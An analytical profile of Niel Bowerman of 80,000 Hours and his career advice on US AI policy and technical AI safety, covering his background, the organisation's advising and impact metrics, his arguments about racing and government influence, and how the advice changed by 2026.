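# Niel Bowerman's career advice on AI safety and AI policy

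## From climate physics to advising people on AI careers

Niel Bowerman is the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free advice on careers with large social impact. He trained as a climate physicist at Oxford, worked there for a young charity and a research institute, and joined 80,000 Hours in 2017 to advise people who wanted to work on AI policy. Some of the organisation's advice on AI careers is published under his name, but far more is published only under the organisation's. He was also just one of its staff until he became chief executive in 2024, so the positions 80,000 Hours has published are not necessarily his.

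80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded it, and it grew from a lecture into a student society and then into a charity. It publishes articles and a podcast, runs a job board and talks to some of its readers one to one. At the end of 2017 it had eight full-time core staff, including Todd. By early 2026 it had 50, according to its *Half-year update* (2026).

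80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Much of the movement's early effort went into donations, especially to charities that fight global poverty. 80,000 Hours, however, argued that a person's working time may matter more than their money, because some important fields are short of suitable people rather than funds. Its staff call such a shortage a talent gap.

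80,000 Hours also uses the term career capital for the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make a person more useful later. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) distinguishes flexible career capital, which helps on many paths, from narrow career capital, which helps on a few. Management consulting builds the flexible kind, while graduate work on AI safety builds mostly the narrow kind. The staff had noticed readers of their career guide going into consulting and software engineering to build career capital. They thought this was rarely the best start for someone who already wanted to work on a problem like AI, and they blamed the guide for putting too much weight on flexibility.

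Bowerman's advice covers two main kinds of AI work. Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended, and it mostly draws people with quantitative degrees. AI policy is work on the laws, norms, agreements and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, and it is open to lawyers, political scientists and civil servants. The 2017 review also had a category for support roles, usually operations and management at AI research organisations. Most of Bowerman's work between leaving climate science and joining 80,000 Hours was closer to support than to technical safety or policy.

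### A climate physicist changes course

Bowerman's Oxford research was about how much carbon dioxide the world can emit without warming too much. The University of Oxford's *Cumulative carbon emissions targets for climate policy*, an official account of the work and its influence, lists him as a contributor to a group led by the physicist Myles Allen. The group ran simple climate models over 250 possible emission pathways and found that peak warming depended mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide released, and very little on when it was released. Holding the most likely warming from carbon dioxide to 2°C would require keeping total emissions since industrialisation within a trillion tonnes of carbon, about half of which had already been emitted.

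Bowerman was a student sponsored by the Met Office, Britain's weather service, and a research assistant in 2009. He was lead author on a 2011 paper that showed the result held for a broader range of scenarios, up to 2200. The result bore directly on policy because it implied that governments should limit total emissions, not just the rate in a given year.

Bowerman originally planned to advise charities or governments on climate policy or climate science, according to *Niel Bowerman*, a profile on the 80,000 Hours website. He had already begun this work. According to the profile, he was a member of President Obama's Energy and Environment Policy Team and climate science advisor to the Office of the President of the Maldives, a low-lying island state.

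Then he went to an event in Oxford held by Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. There he heard the case for earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. According to the profile, he immediately began rethinking his plans. He considered a career in finance for several months, then decided to work at effective altruist organisations instead. Bowerman has written on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that he came into the movement "via global health", which fits the event he attended.

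He helped to set up 80,000 Hours and to found the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that supports the wider movement. The profile credits him with co-founding the Centre's outreach group, while his short biography in 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* and KCRW's *Niel Bowerman*, a guest page from the American broadcaster, describe him as a co-founder of the Centre itself. MacAskill, who was the Centre's president, also calls himself a co-founder. These descriptions are compatible, but the one that mentions outreach tells more about what Bowerman did there. In a forum thread about selling books on effective altruism, for example, he explained that the Centre was coordinating the worldwide marketing campaign for *The Most Good You Can Do*, by the philosopher Peter Singer, with partners including an American publicity firm, Yale University Press and the Australian publisher Text Publishing.

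### The Future of Humanity Institute

He next worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It opened in 2005 with money from what is now the Oxford Martin School. Its researchers worked on what the school's *The Future of Humanity Institute* calls "long term and big picture questions for humanity". By 2016 these included technical AI safety, AI strategy and the risks of biotechnology.

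As Assistant Director, Bowerman worked on operations, fundraising and communicating the institute's research to the media, according to the 80,000 Hours profile. He did not lead research. According to the profile, his work contributed to the institute raising an additional £3 million and "roughly doubling in size", and the money allowed it to hire more researchers on catastrophic risks from AI and biosecurity.

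Both figures come from an organisation that he had helped to set up and would later lead, and the profile gives no dates for them. In its annual review for 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute reported £1.4 million in newly pledged funding and growth of one third, to around 24 people, which implies about 18 the year before. These numbers cover only one year, so £3 million and a doubling in size are plausible over a longer period, but the review doesn't confirm either figure or show how much of the growth was due to Bowerman.

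In its review, the institute named its recruits for the year, including Miles Brundage for AI policy and Piers Millett for biotechnology, but did not credit Bowerman with hiring any of them. The review mentions him once, for giving evidence on the ethics of AI to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. So he had at least some first-hand contact with policymakers before he started advising others on how to become policymakers.

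### Posts at 80,000 Hours

Bowerman was on the 80,000 Hours team in 2013, left, and came back in 2017 after his years at the institute. People who write that he "joined" in 2017 mean his return.

His first job title after that return is less clear. In an older copy of his profile, under an update dated October 2017, 80,000 Hours called him Director of Special Projects. Two months later, its annual review listed him as a full-time AI policy specialist, with a task and a manager, and at the end of 2018 the organisation counted him as one of its advisors. The reviews are more detailed, so "AI policy specialist" is the better description of what he was hired to do. He may have held both titles, or somebody may have edited the profile later without changing the date.

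A forum profile from some years later calls Bowerman Director of One-on-one Programmes and Job Board in its headline and Director of Special Projects in the text below, where he says his role "changes quarter-to-quarter". He lists his work in order of the time it took: strategy for the whole organisation, special projects such as a survey of people who work on the long-term future, the job board, and some operations. One of his comments on the page praises the launch of MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*, which came out in 2022, so this copy dates from that year or soon after. By then he spent most of his time running the organisation rather than advising individuals.

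80,000 Hours changed CEO several times in this period. After ten years as CEO, Todd became President and Howie Lempel replaced him, a change that 80,000 Hours (2022) announced in May 2022. Brenton Mayer served as interim CEO from late 2022, around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. 80,000 Hours had presented FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a model of earning to give, and it later apologised for doing so. It appointed Bowerman CEO in January 2024, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025.

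Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sat on the five-person selection committee with MacAskill, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Simran Dhaliwal and Max Daniel. They considered three internal candidates and dozens of others, using staff surveys, work tests and the candidates' own accounts of their biggest successes and mistakes. In *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*, Wiblin singled out Bowerman's drive, his use of evidence in hard strategic decisions and his clear vision for the organisation. The committee also liked his candour about his weaknesses and his habit of asking for frank feedback. The Future of Humanity Institute had hired both MacAskill and Greaves in 2016, while Bowerman was there. The committee knew him well, so they had better information than a stranger would have had, but their praise is less independent than an outside assessment.

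As CEO, he oversaw 80,000 Hours' legal separation from its former parent charity, Effective Ventures, on 1 April 2025, and its shift in focus towards artificial general intelligence the same year. The organisation still listed him as CEO in late November 2026.

### How one-on-one advising worked

When Bowerman returned in 2017, 80,000 Hours had just rebuilt its service around individual conversations. It had given up workshops that February, because staff found that an hour spent with a carefully chosen person led to more career changes than an hour spent on a group. The procedure, as the 2017 review lays it out, went like this:

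1. A reader came across an appeal on the website and applied. The article on risks from AI, for instance, ended with an offer of help to anyone who wanted to work on AI safety.
2. Staff selected the people they thought they could help most and who had the best chance of entering one of the organisation's priority careers. Roughly the top fifth of applicants got through.
3. The applicant wrote out their plans and their questions.
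4. An advisor talked to them on Skype for 30 to 60 minutes. The first part of the call dealt with the uncertainties that stood between the person and a decision. The rest was about action, with suggestions of particular jobs and sources of funding.
5. The advisor introduced them to specialists in the field.
6. With some people the advisor kept in touch by email or arranged more meetings, and staff later checked whether they had changed course.

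In September 2017 the site had about 163,000 visitors, of whom some 3,000 spent at least five minutes on an article about a particular problem or career. That month 225 people applied and 41 got a call. The staff expected about eight of those 41 to make a large career change within 18 months. The month's spending was $65,000, or roughly $8,100 per expected change, not counting what the staff could have achieved in other jobs.

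Bowerman's post was an experiment added to this system. The 2017 review describes his task as "finding and filling the most pressing talent gaps" in AI policy. Two or three generalist advisors would talk to people first and pass the promising ones on to a specialist who knew the field, its employers and its vacancies. If this worked for AI policy, 80,000 Hours planned to hire specialists for its other priority careers. It compared their role to that of a foundation's grantmaker, except that they would allocate people instead of money. Peter McIntyre, one of the two generalist advisors at the time, managed Bowerman.

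In the same review, the staff also listed encouraging unqualified people to enter areas such as AI policy as one of the ways their work could do harm. It is difficult to contribute in these areas, and a clumsy project can make things worse for everyone else. Their remedies were to stress expertise and filter applicants more strictly.

Demand soon exceeded the supply of advisors. In its annual review of December 2018, 80,000 Hours reported that its team had together advised 217 people that year, and that about 80% of them said they would recommend the service. Another 3,800 had signed up to an unpromoted waiting list, and over 1,000 were still on it on 1 December. By then Michelle Hutchinson and Bowerman were the only advisors, as McIntyre had moved mostly to headhunting. The 80% figure is only limited evidence that the advice helped, because staff had picked people who seemed easy to help,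 and people can enjoy a conversation that doesn't change what they do.

### What a plan change measures

80,000 Hours measured its effect on careers in its own unit, the plan change. It counted one when a person switched to a career that they expected to do more good, at least partly because of its advice. By 2018 it was rating each change 1, 10, 100 or 1000, according to how much extra good it expected its own contribution to do. A successful move into a priority career was generally rated at least 10, and a larger shift into a more senior position was rated 100. The 2018 review reported the number of each as follows.

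| Rating | Recorded in 2017 | Recorded in 2018 | Total since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632 | 487 | 1,986 |
| 10 | 50 | 38 | 133 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The year's score was a weighted sum of these changes. A few people dominate it, because one change rated 1000 counts as much as a hundred rated 10. The score fell in 2018 partly because no second change was rated 1000.

It is harder to estimate what would have happened without the advice. Suppose a career switch would be worth 100 points if 80,000 Hours had been wholly responsible for it. If there was an 80% chance that the person would have made the same switch anyway, 80,000 Hours should get only 20 points. If the advice brought the switch forward by two years, it should get credit only for those two years. The staff made such adjustments, ranging from 20% or less to 80% or more, but each relied on a guess about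 what the person would otherwise have done.

Credit is also hard to divide. An advisor might suggest a field to someone and introduce them to an expert, who then spends months helping them. The 2018 review says 80,000 Hours was only partly responsible for the results, even where the change could not have happened without it.

Much of the evidence was also self-reported. After the 2018 review came out, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the highest-rated career changes in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Several gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' staff admit they were "overly credulous" about how easy it is to change a career.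 They were unsure about the exact size of the correction but adopted a standard similar to Cotra's. Five changes once rated 100 or more failed it.

Harm was even harder to count. 80,000 Hours only began tracking negative plan changes in 2018, and recorded four small ones. It later learned that, in a call before 2019, an unnamed advisor had been too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person being advised published the research to advance their career and later regretted it.

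The evidence was thinner for the specialist AI policy advising that Bowerman had come to try out than for advising in general. According to the 2018 review, it was expected to be at least as effective as general advising at producing changes rated 10 or more, but there was "only" preliminary data to show this. The review's most detailed success story in AI policy was McIntyre's rather than Bowerman's. Cullen O'Keefe, a Harvard law student who had been planning on corporate, environmental or prison law, applied for advice in 2017. McIntyre suggested AI policy and made the introductions that led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI, at the Future of Humanity Institute. Bowerman's private advice during those two years is mostly unrecorded, but in 2019 he set out his own case publicly in an article addressed to Americans.

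## The case for Americans to build expertise in AI policy

Bowerman mainly argues that a significant number of people should build the expertise to work on US policy towards advanced AI. He thinks it may be one of the best careers available to a thoughtful American who can get into a leading graduate school. 80,000 Hours published his article as *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* on 31 January 2019, and released a revised version, now titled *Working in US AI policy*, on 31 July 2023. Bowerman is still the named author, although he writes as "we" at 80,000 Hours and the organisation doesn't say who made the revisions.

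80,000 Hours didn't mark the changes either, but parts of the 2019 text survive in its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, which included the original summary, and on Giving Compass, a website for donors, which kept a few paragraphs from the body. The 2019 text already made the core argument that government is a key actor, that a race would be dangerous, and that there was room for hundreds of people. The 2023 revision changed "a chance" of having little social impact to "a significant chance". It also added catastrophic risks to the opening, dropped a remark that governments had engaged little with speculative, long-term risks, and added quotations from President Biden and Senator Chuck Schumer, both from the summer of 2023. The estimates discussed below come from the revised text, and most of them could date from either year.

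The evidence came mostly from conversations 80,000 Hours had with three senior US government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and several outside advisors to government, AI researchers, and experts from foundations and nonprofits. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees could describe having had a large positive effect, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or moving billions to a better use. Bowerman admits that nobody vetted these stories. He concludes only that such officials feel they can sometimes have a large influence, which is about as much as the interviews can support. People who tried government work and gave up might have told different stories, but 80,000 Hours does not list them as a group it interviewed.

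### Why racing is a coordination problem

Suppose two companies are building similar AI systems, and each must decide how much to spend on safety research. Each would prefer that both be careful. But each fears falling behind if it alone is careful, so both cut their safety work and end up with riskier systems than they wanted. In a coordination problem like this, everyone acts sensibly given what they expect from the others, but the result is worse for all of them. Bowerman calls this version a race to the bottom on safety, and thinks it could happen between states as well as companies.

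A mistaken belief that others are racing can have the same effect. In a footnote, Bowerman credits the scholar Ben Buchanan with the point that a country that decides not to race must also convince its rival that it isn't racing, and countries have often misread each other. The parties might avoid a race by committing credibly, in advance, to share the benefits of advanced AI widely, so that they would lose less by coming second.

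Governments could help by imposing the same safety rules on every company, so that no company loses by being careful. They could also make things worse by joining the race. Bowerman therefore wants people with AI expertise to work on diplomacy, safety standards, a possible licensing system, and measures that affect the race, such as investment controls and visas. He focuses mainly on "advanced AI systems", a deliberately vague term for AI substantially more capable than today's. The term includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines, following OpenAI's charter, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

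### The four reasons

Bowerman gives four reasons for an individual American to build expertise in AI policy. The US government is powerful and likely to get involved in advanced AI, one person can have real influence inside it, the government lacks people who understand AI, and a government career leaves good options if the plan fails.

Bowerman illustrates the federal government's power with its budget of about $6.4 trillion a year, roughly the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies. The government can also tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and make companies put its contracts first. He expected the military and intelligence agencies to take an interest in AI because the United States relies on a technological lead over its adversaries.

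Bowerman argues that individuals can have influence because elected officials are generalists who depend on specialists both for their priorities and for carrying them out. Federal employees told him that they had rarely been responsible for something remarkably good, and had more often stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm. He finds this encouraging because it means someone can be useful without launching a great programme.

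He also tries to quantify influence by dividing the discretionary federal budget, the part Congress sets each year, by the number of people at different levels. The last column below repeats the calculation with the budget figure in his main text.

| Group | People | Budget per person in the article | Budget per person at $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
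| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

The Senior Executive Service (SES) is the layer of officials just below political appointees. Bowerman's text gives the discretionary budget as $1.2 trillion, but the numbers in his table are only consistent with $1.7 trillion, a 2022 figure that appears in a footnote. Presumably someone updated the table in 2023 but not the sentence. The error doesn't affect the argument much, since $300 million per appointee is still a lot of money.

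Double counting is a bigger problem, as Bowerman warns. An appointee, the SES official under them and that official's employee can't all control the same dollar, so he treats the figures as closer to an upper limit. He also guesses that the method underestimates the influence of senior people. That can't be true of the average political appointee, because the $425 million figure already assumes that appointees control the whole budget. The table also doesn't measure influence over AI, and some of the most valuable actions, such as negotiating an agreement to avoid a race, would cost very little.

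Bowerman also argues that working in AI policy keeps other careers open. Someone in a national security job could work on biological threats or on preventing a great power war if AI policy didn't work out. They would also have learned to manage people and projects, which other employers value. Bowerman concedes that senior officials spend most of their time on issues unrelated to AI, that some of what they learn doesn't transfer, and that serving one party's administration can rule them out of the other's.

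### The odds of promotion and the need for 200 people

To estimate an entrant's chances of reaching a senior post, Bowerman uses what he calls a "very simplistic model", in which only federal employees in Washington get promoted into the SES. He estimates that the average Washington employee will spend 6% of their career in the SES. He doesn't show how he calculated this, and his other figures imply a lower number. He puts the SES at about 7,000 positions, which is 1.9% of the 370,000 employees in Washington. A result of 6% would require a workforce of around 117,000 or some further adjustment.

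The share of a career spent in the SES is also different from the chance of getting in. If those who get in spend a fifth of their careers there, an average share of 6% means that 30% of employees get in at some point, and an average share of 1.9% means that just under 10% do. The model also gives an ambitious lawyer and a clerk who doesn't want promotion the same chance of rising, and it leaves out people who leave government or join it late.

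Bowerman guesses that his readers would do better than average, especially those from top law and policy schools. He has no data, only the received wisdom in Washington about Yale and Harvard law graduates. He also cites an earlier 80,000 Hours estimate that graduates of those two law schools had a 1 in 8 to 1 in 12 chance of getting into Congress if they tried. This adds little support for his guess, because winning an election is very different from rising through the civil service.

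Bowerman bases his estimate of how many people the field needs on the number of senior posts to fill. He thinks at least 20 senior offices will probably deal with advanced AI, and would like each to have at least one senior person who understands the subject. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, filling 20 posts takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 entrants. At 5% it takes 400, and at 20% it takes 100.

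The number of people needed is therefore in the hundreds for any plausible chance of promotion, which is all Bowerman claims. I still lean towards the higher figures, because his 10% is the chance of reaching any senior role, not specifically one of the 20 that matter, and he notes that very few political appointments relate to AI. If half of those who reached senior roles ended up outside those 20, the chance would fall to 5% and the number needed would double. Turnover would raise the number further, since most political appointees leave with their president.

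He also cautioned that an ideal headcount doesn't account for what these people could have achieved elsewhere, and that each extra entrant adds less as the field fills up. He thought the field was still far from full.

### His objections to his own case

Bowerman expects the median person who takes this path to have little social impact. For someone to have a very large impact, he thinks several things must be true at once:

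- They are in the right place at the right time.
- They have the foresight and the expertise to take the right actions.
- AI has major potential downsides or upsides.
- The coordination problem is solvable, but not so easy that others would solve it anyway.
- The development of AI includes critical junctures or something similar, such as strong feedback loops.

He gives no probabilities for the five conditions. If they were independent and each had an even chance, all five would hold about 3% of the time. The last three are the same for everyone, so sending more people doesn't reduce the risk that one of them fails. At even odds, all three would hold only one time in eight, and otherwise none of the 200 entrants would have the large impact.

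A critical juncture is a moment when people make decisions that determine the course of later events and are hard to reverse. Bowerman's examples, taken from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, include a war caused partly by tension over AI, a brief chance to build a better coordinated international order, and AI that lets a totalitarian government entrench itself permanently. Such moments may never come if AI develops gradually. Even if they do, people at the time may not be able to influence them. Bowerman doubts that a smart, motivated person living through the industrial revolution could have made it go better in the long run.

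He thinks critical junctures are most plausible if AGI arrives suddenly or unexpectedly, and suggests readers might focus on those scenarios. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours published a successor article, *The US AI policy landscape*, which uses the less demanding idea of a policy window, a period when a crisis or discovery suddenly makes action possible. For example, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The results of a policy window don't have to be irreversible, so having experts in place is useful even if AI develops gradually. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", which also favours people already in post when something happens.

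Coordination may also fail, and Bowerman, a former climate scientist, uses carbon emissions as his example. Countries had negotiated for around three decades, few had legally binding targets, and global emissions were still rising. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, worked much better. Emissions of many ozone-destroying gases fell dramatically, and the ozone hole is slowly shrinking. But those gases mattered far less to the economy than fossil fuels, and replacing them was much cheaper.

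AI has something in common with both. Being ahead could be very valuable, so anyone who holds back could give up a lot. But only a few companies and governments may be able to build the most advanced systems, and a few parties can agree more easily than nearly 200 countries.

Bowerman responds to these objections by appealing to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a policy career has a 3% chance of success and success is worth 100 units, while a safer career is certain to produce one unit. The policy career is then worth three units on average, more than the safer one, even though it will probably achieve nothing. This is a good answer to the complaint that most entrants will have little impact.

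Bowerman also worries that governments are so unpredictable that it can be hard to tell whether an action does good or harm, and the expected-value argument answers this worry much less well. If the same career also has a 2% chance of doing 100 units of damage, its expected value falls to one unit, the same as the safer job's. He also says he doesn't know how much caring about the long-term effects of AI would improve someone's decisions compared with those of a typical talented official. If it wouldn't improve them much, most of the 100 units of benefit would have happened anyway. He never estimates the size of the benefit or the probability of harm, so his claim that the expected value is high rests on judgement.

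### The risk of making things worse

Bowerman takes the risk of doing harm seriously. His main advice is to be thoughtful and honest, because any scheming can backfire, especially in a field this uncertain. He warns that bad behaviour by someone linked to a small community such as effective altruism could damage other members who want to work with government. He also tells readers to keep track of where confidential information came from and who may see it. Another risk is that government involvement could itself speed up a race to the bottom.

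*AI policy in the US government*, a newer career review from 80,000 Hours, is blunter and lists among the drawbacks a higher risk of accidental harm than in most other AI governance careers. Someone might tie AI safety to one political camp, give the impression that the risks are under control when they aren't, or suppress a technology that would have been very useful. A bad law is also much harder to reverse than a bad think-tank report.

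The worry about reputation has some basis. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies in 2024 about AI fellows whom outside organisations had helped place in government. He suggested that the fellows were shaping policy to benefit those organisations' funders. Whether or not that was fair, it put all the fellows under suspicion, including those who had done nothing wrong.

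### Did government turn out to matter?

The US government has acted on AI, although so far mostly through the executive branch. President Biden put sweeping restrictions on exports of advanced chips, and President Trump rolled back the broad controls in 2025, according to *The US AI policy landscape*. A later executive order on cybersecurity set up a voluntary 30-day testing programme for AI models before their release. The intelligence agencies run most of it and its details are to be classified, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. This fits Bowerman's prediction that the national security community would get involved.

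Congress has done much less. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At about the same time, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus among lawmakers and a president still opposed to regulation. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November elections was a fairly weak measure on AI's electricity costs.

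This complicates Bowerman's argument, because a safety-minded official can't necessarily get much done in a powerful government. White House staff have to advance the administration's policies even when they disagree with them. The reversal on chips also shows how quickly a new president can undo the work of people who succeeded under the last one. Some of the activity has moved to the states, but Bowerman's article is almost entirely about the federal government. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in the first part of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

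### Does government still lack expertise?

In 2019 Bowerman relied on what he had heard from senior staff in government and AI companies, and on complaints from speakers at every national security and technology conference that 80,000 Hours had attended. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had a similar impression, saying in the 2019 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* that every congressional staffer he knew wanted more to read on AI.

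The evidence is better now, and it mostly supports Bowerman. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that Congress has "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". He said staffers come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" but has given no further direction. Hammond's employer trains such staff, so he has some interest in saying this, but the history supports him. Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years, and abolished it in the 1990s. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, set up a science and technology team to take on part of that role, and the team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Meanwhile, Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 across all issues, including AI.

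Federal agencies are short of people as well. They more than doubled their reported use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* reports that officials at four agencies, including the Defense Department, told GAO they had too few data scientists and software engineers to define their needs or judge vendors. GAO also found that the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

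However, a shortage of experts doesn't guarantee jobs for them. Bowerman described the government as "somewhat keen to hire", but it has since cut staff. The IRS lost 63 people from its research and analytics unit in 2025, among dozens of departures that affected its AI work, according to CDO Magazine's *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid Staff Cuts* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human checking what AI systems do. Congress could fund more expertise at any time, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that it doesn't seem to want to.

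Many of the gaps are also for engineers and data scientists, as Bowerman expected, and filling them wouldn't necessarily put anyone who worries about catastrophic risks near a major decision. Some parts of government do plan to recruit. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO intends to hire AI experts under its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032. But an American who follows Bowerman's advice now should check that an office has the money and permission to hire, as well as a need for what they know.

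## Which jobs he recommends, and to whom

For someone who wants to shape US policy on AI, Bowerman's first choice is usually not a government job. In the text that 80,000 Hours revised in 2023, he gives different advice to three groups of people:

- Someone who can get an AI policy job at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel or OpenAI should generally take it over a similarly senior job in Washington, and perhaps move into government later.
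- Someone who has a doctorate from a top-ten computer science department, or could get one, should consider technical AI safety, for example on a company's safety team.
- Other Americans who suit the work should aim for US policy.

At least part of this list is newer than the 2019 original, because Anthropic didn't exist until 2021. The 2019 summary already recommended top graduate schools in law, policy, international relations and machine learning, but it didn't mention company jobs.

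Bowerman thinks government work suits people with good judgement who build relationships easily and can tolerate a large bureaucracy. Government pays much less than companies do, and officials who want to rise quickly often work up to 80 hours a week. The work is probably a poor fit for people who are unwilling to wear a suit every day. Many national security jobs also require a security clearance, which is harder to get for someone who has recently used drugs, holds dual citizenship or has many close friends abroad.

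### Ways into government

Bowerman ranks seven routes for people early in their careers. He calls the order highly uncertain and says it depends on the person and the particular job.

| Rank | Route | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy or machine learning research at an AI company | Builds skills before a move into government |
| 2 | A fellowship that comes with a government job | Presidential Management Fellows for people with new advanced degrees; TechCongress for mid-career technologists; others for scientists and engineers |
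| 3 | Graduate research on policy for advanced AI | Gives practice in original research |
| 4 | A Washington think tank | Very competitive |
| 5 | Congressional staff | The aim is to move onto a relevant committee |
| 6 | A prestigious law or master's degree, then a federal job | Law or policy at a top-six school, or machine learning at a top-ten department |
| 7 | Technical contractor for a government research agency | Can lead to managing research programmes worth over $10 million a year |

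He advises against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because rising from the bottom is very hard. A law degree or a relevant master's lets someone start higher, which is why federal employment still appears as the sixth route. He prefers a job in Congress for most new graduates because he thinks they will learn more and make better contacts there.

He also advises against joining the military as a way into AI policy. There are many ranks to climb and many competitors, and the early years have nothing to do with AI. He is more positive about people who are already in the military, if they went to an elite academy such as West Point or have reached the rank of army captain.

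People with government experience also regularly told 80,000 Hours that a newcomer should find someone who is rising quickly and could become the most senior official in their field, win that person's trust and become indispensable to them. They thought this, done well, could bring influence faster than almost any other route. But they may have been thinking mostly of cases where it worked. Someone who attaches themselves to a political appointee may also lose their position when that person leaves.

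### What has changed since 2023

President Trump signed an executive order on 19 February 2025 to end the Presidential Management Fellows programme. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours still named the programme as a way into the White House and its offices, but it had removed the mention by October. In March 2025 Trump also ordered the Wilson Center, one of the think tanks Bowerman had recommended, to shrink to the minimum the law requires.

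The broader advice has changed less. In its October 2026 guidance, 80,000 Hours still calls fellowships one of the best ways into policy, though many require an advanced degree. It still advises against starting in a low-level civil service job. For people who want to work in Congress, it suggests joining the staff of a member who is active on AI and later moving to a committee, where staff are more involved in writing laws. It also says junior think-tank jobs are particularly good preparation for government.

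The newer guidance gives more attention to state governments, which move faster than the federal government and have less competition for jobs. It favours California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington state, but warns that federal law could override what they do. It also suggests working on election campaigns, since a winning candidate needs staff. Bowerman had listed several Defense Department offices as potentially influential, but 80,000 Hours now sees significant potential for harm there and says it has recommended few of the department's jobs.

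The two texts also differ on how soon to specialise. In 2023 Bowerman thought it might help to get experience directly related to AI, because interest in the subject had grown. In *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours tells people early in their careers not to wait for AI jobs. A congressional intern, for example, won't specialise in AI risks but will learn how policy is made and meet people who make it. This is sensible advice when there are few entry-level jobs on AI.

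Party politics matters more than the 2023 ranking suggests. 80,000 Hours now warns that ties to one party, including past donations, can effectively rule someone out of many jobs with the other. A connection to effective altruism may also be a handicap. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". People who found their career through 80,000 Hours would probably find it harder to become political appointees under this administration, even if well qualified.

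### Why he puts company jobs first

Bowerman says that AI policy work inside key governments is more neglected than work at leading AI companies. By this he means that fewer people do it relative to its importance, which is normally a reason to send more people there. But he recommends company jobs first, for five reasons:

1. In the near term, the leading companies probably matter more to the development of AI than the US government does.
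2. They have fewer senior people, so each senior role probably has more influence.
3. It should be fairly easy to move from a company's policy team into government.
4. Company staff are less likely to have to work on unimportant problems to get promoted.
5. They will probably learn more about AI than they could almost anywhere else.

These reasons are compatible with government being more neglected, because a government office might badly need an AI expert and still have little say over what companies build. Bowerman's argument is also partly about the order of jobs, since someone can learn about AI at a company and then take that knowledge to a government that lacks it.

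That part of the argument only works if enough people move from companies into government. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone has ten years to work. A year at a company is worth 8 units, and a year in government is worth 10, or 15 if they first spend three years at the company. Going straight into government produces 100 units. Three years at the company and seven in government produce 24 + 105 = 129, but staying at the company for all ten produces only 80. If the chance of moving is *p*, starting at the company is worth 80 + 49*p* on average, which is more than 100 only if *p* is above about 41%.

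Some people move from AI companies into government. *What should you do next?*, an 80,000 Hours page for OpenAI staff, gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. People also move the other way, as Dean Ball did when he joined OpenAI after working in the White House. Neither case shows how often a company policy job leads to one in the US government.

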